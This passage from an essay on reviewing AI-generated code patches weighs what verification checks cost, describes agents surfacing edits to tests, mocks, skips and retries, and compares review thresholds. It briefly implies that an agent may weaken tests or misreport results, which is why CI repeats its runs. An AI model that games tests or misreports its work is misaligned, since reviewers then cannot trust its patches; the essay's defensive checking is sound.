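*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study, quotes projects' policies on AI-assisted contributions. The machine-learning library Transformers welcomes contributions that are "coordinated, scoped, and verified", while the graphics editor Aseprite refuses to merge AI-written code. A contributor who understands the patch can at least explain the cause of the defect, which is the first check in the list. But Hora and colleagues studied what the policies say, not whether they reduce wrong merges.

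### When the checks cost more than the fix

Running all ten checks on a small fix to an internal page would cost more than the fix is worth. Suppose the second check in the illustration takes 12 minutes of an engineer's time per patch, worth $20, and each correct patch it blocks wastes another $50. Of the 62 patches that passed the first check, it stops 5.6 wrong ones and 2.7 correct ones. The total cost is 62 × $20 + 2.7 × $50 = $1,375, or about $245 for each wrong patch stopped, so the check is worth running if merging a wrong patch would cost more than roughly that amount.

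The check is therefore worth its cost if a wrong merge does more than $245 of damage on average. A misplaced label on an internal page does far less, but five double charges a day would probably cost the shop more than $245 within a week through refunds, support calls and lost customers.

Agents can also do much of the routine checking. Before it opens a pull request, an agent can run the new test on the old code and list the changed lines that no test ran, along with every edit to a test, mock, skip, retry or timeout. CI should repeat the runs so nobody has to rely on the agent's report. The reviewer then needs only a few minutes to read the results.

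Patches written by people rarely get such an evaluation either, and some of them should. In the GenProg study, students' programs failed held-back tests about as often as the automatic patches did. A person can also add a retry without an idempotency key and charge the customer twice. But a person usually can't try fifty patches against the tests in an afternoon, and reviewers have more time to read what she writes.

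RADAR's thresholds suggest that the record of similar changes is a better basis than authorship for deciding how much to check. By default, a change by a person must rank among the safest 5% to skip review before the merge, while changes from approved RACER instructions need only rank among the safest 50%. The instructions repeatedly produce the same kind of change, so past results are some evidence of how safe the next one is. A one-off bug fix has no comparable record, whether a person or an agent wrote it.
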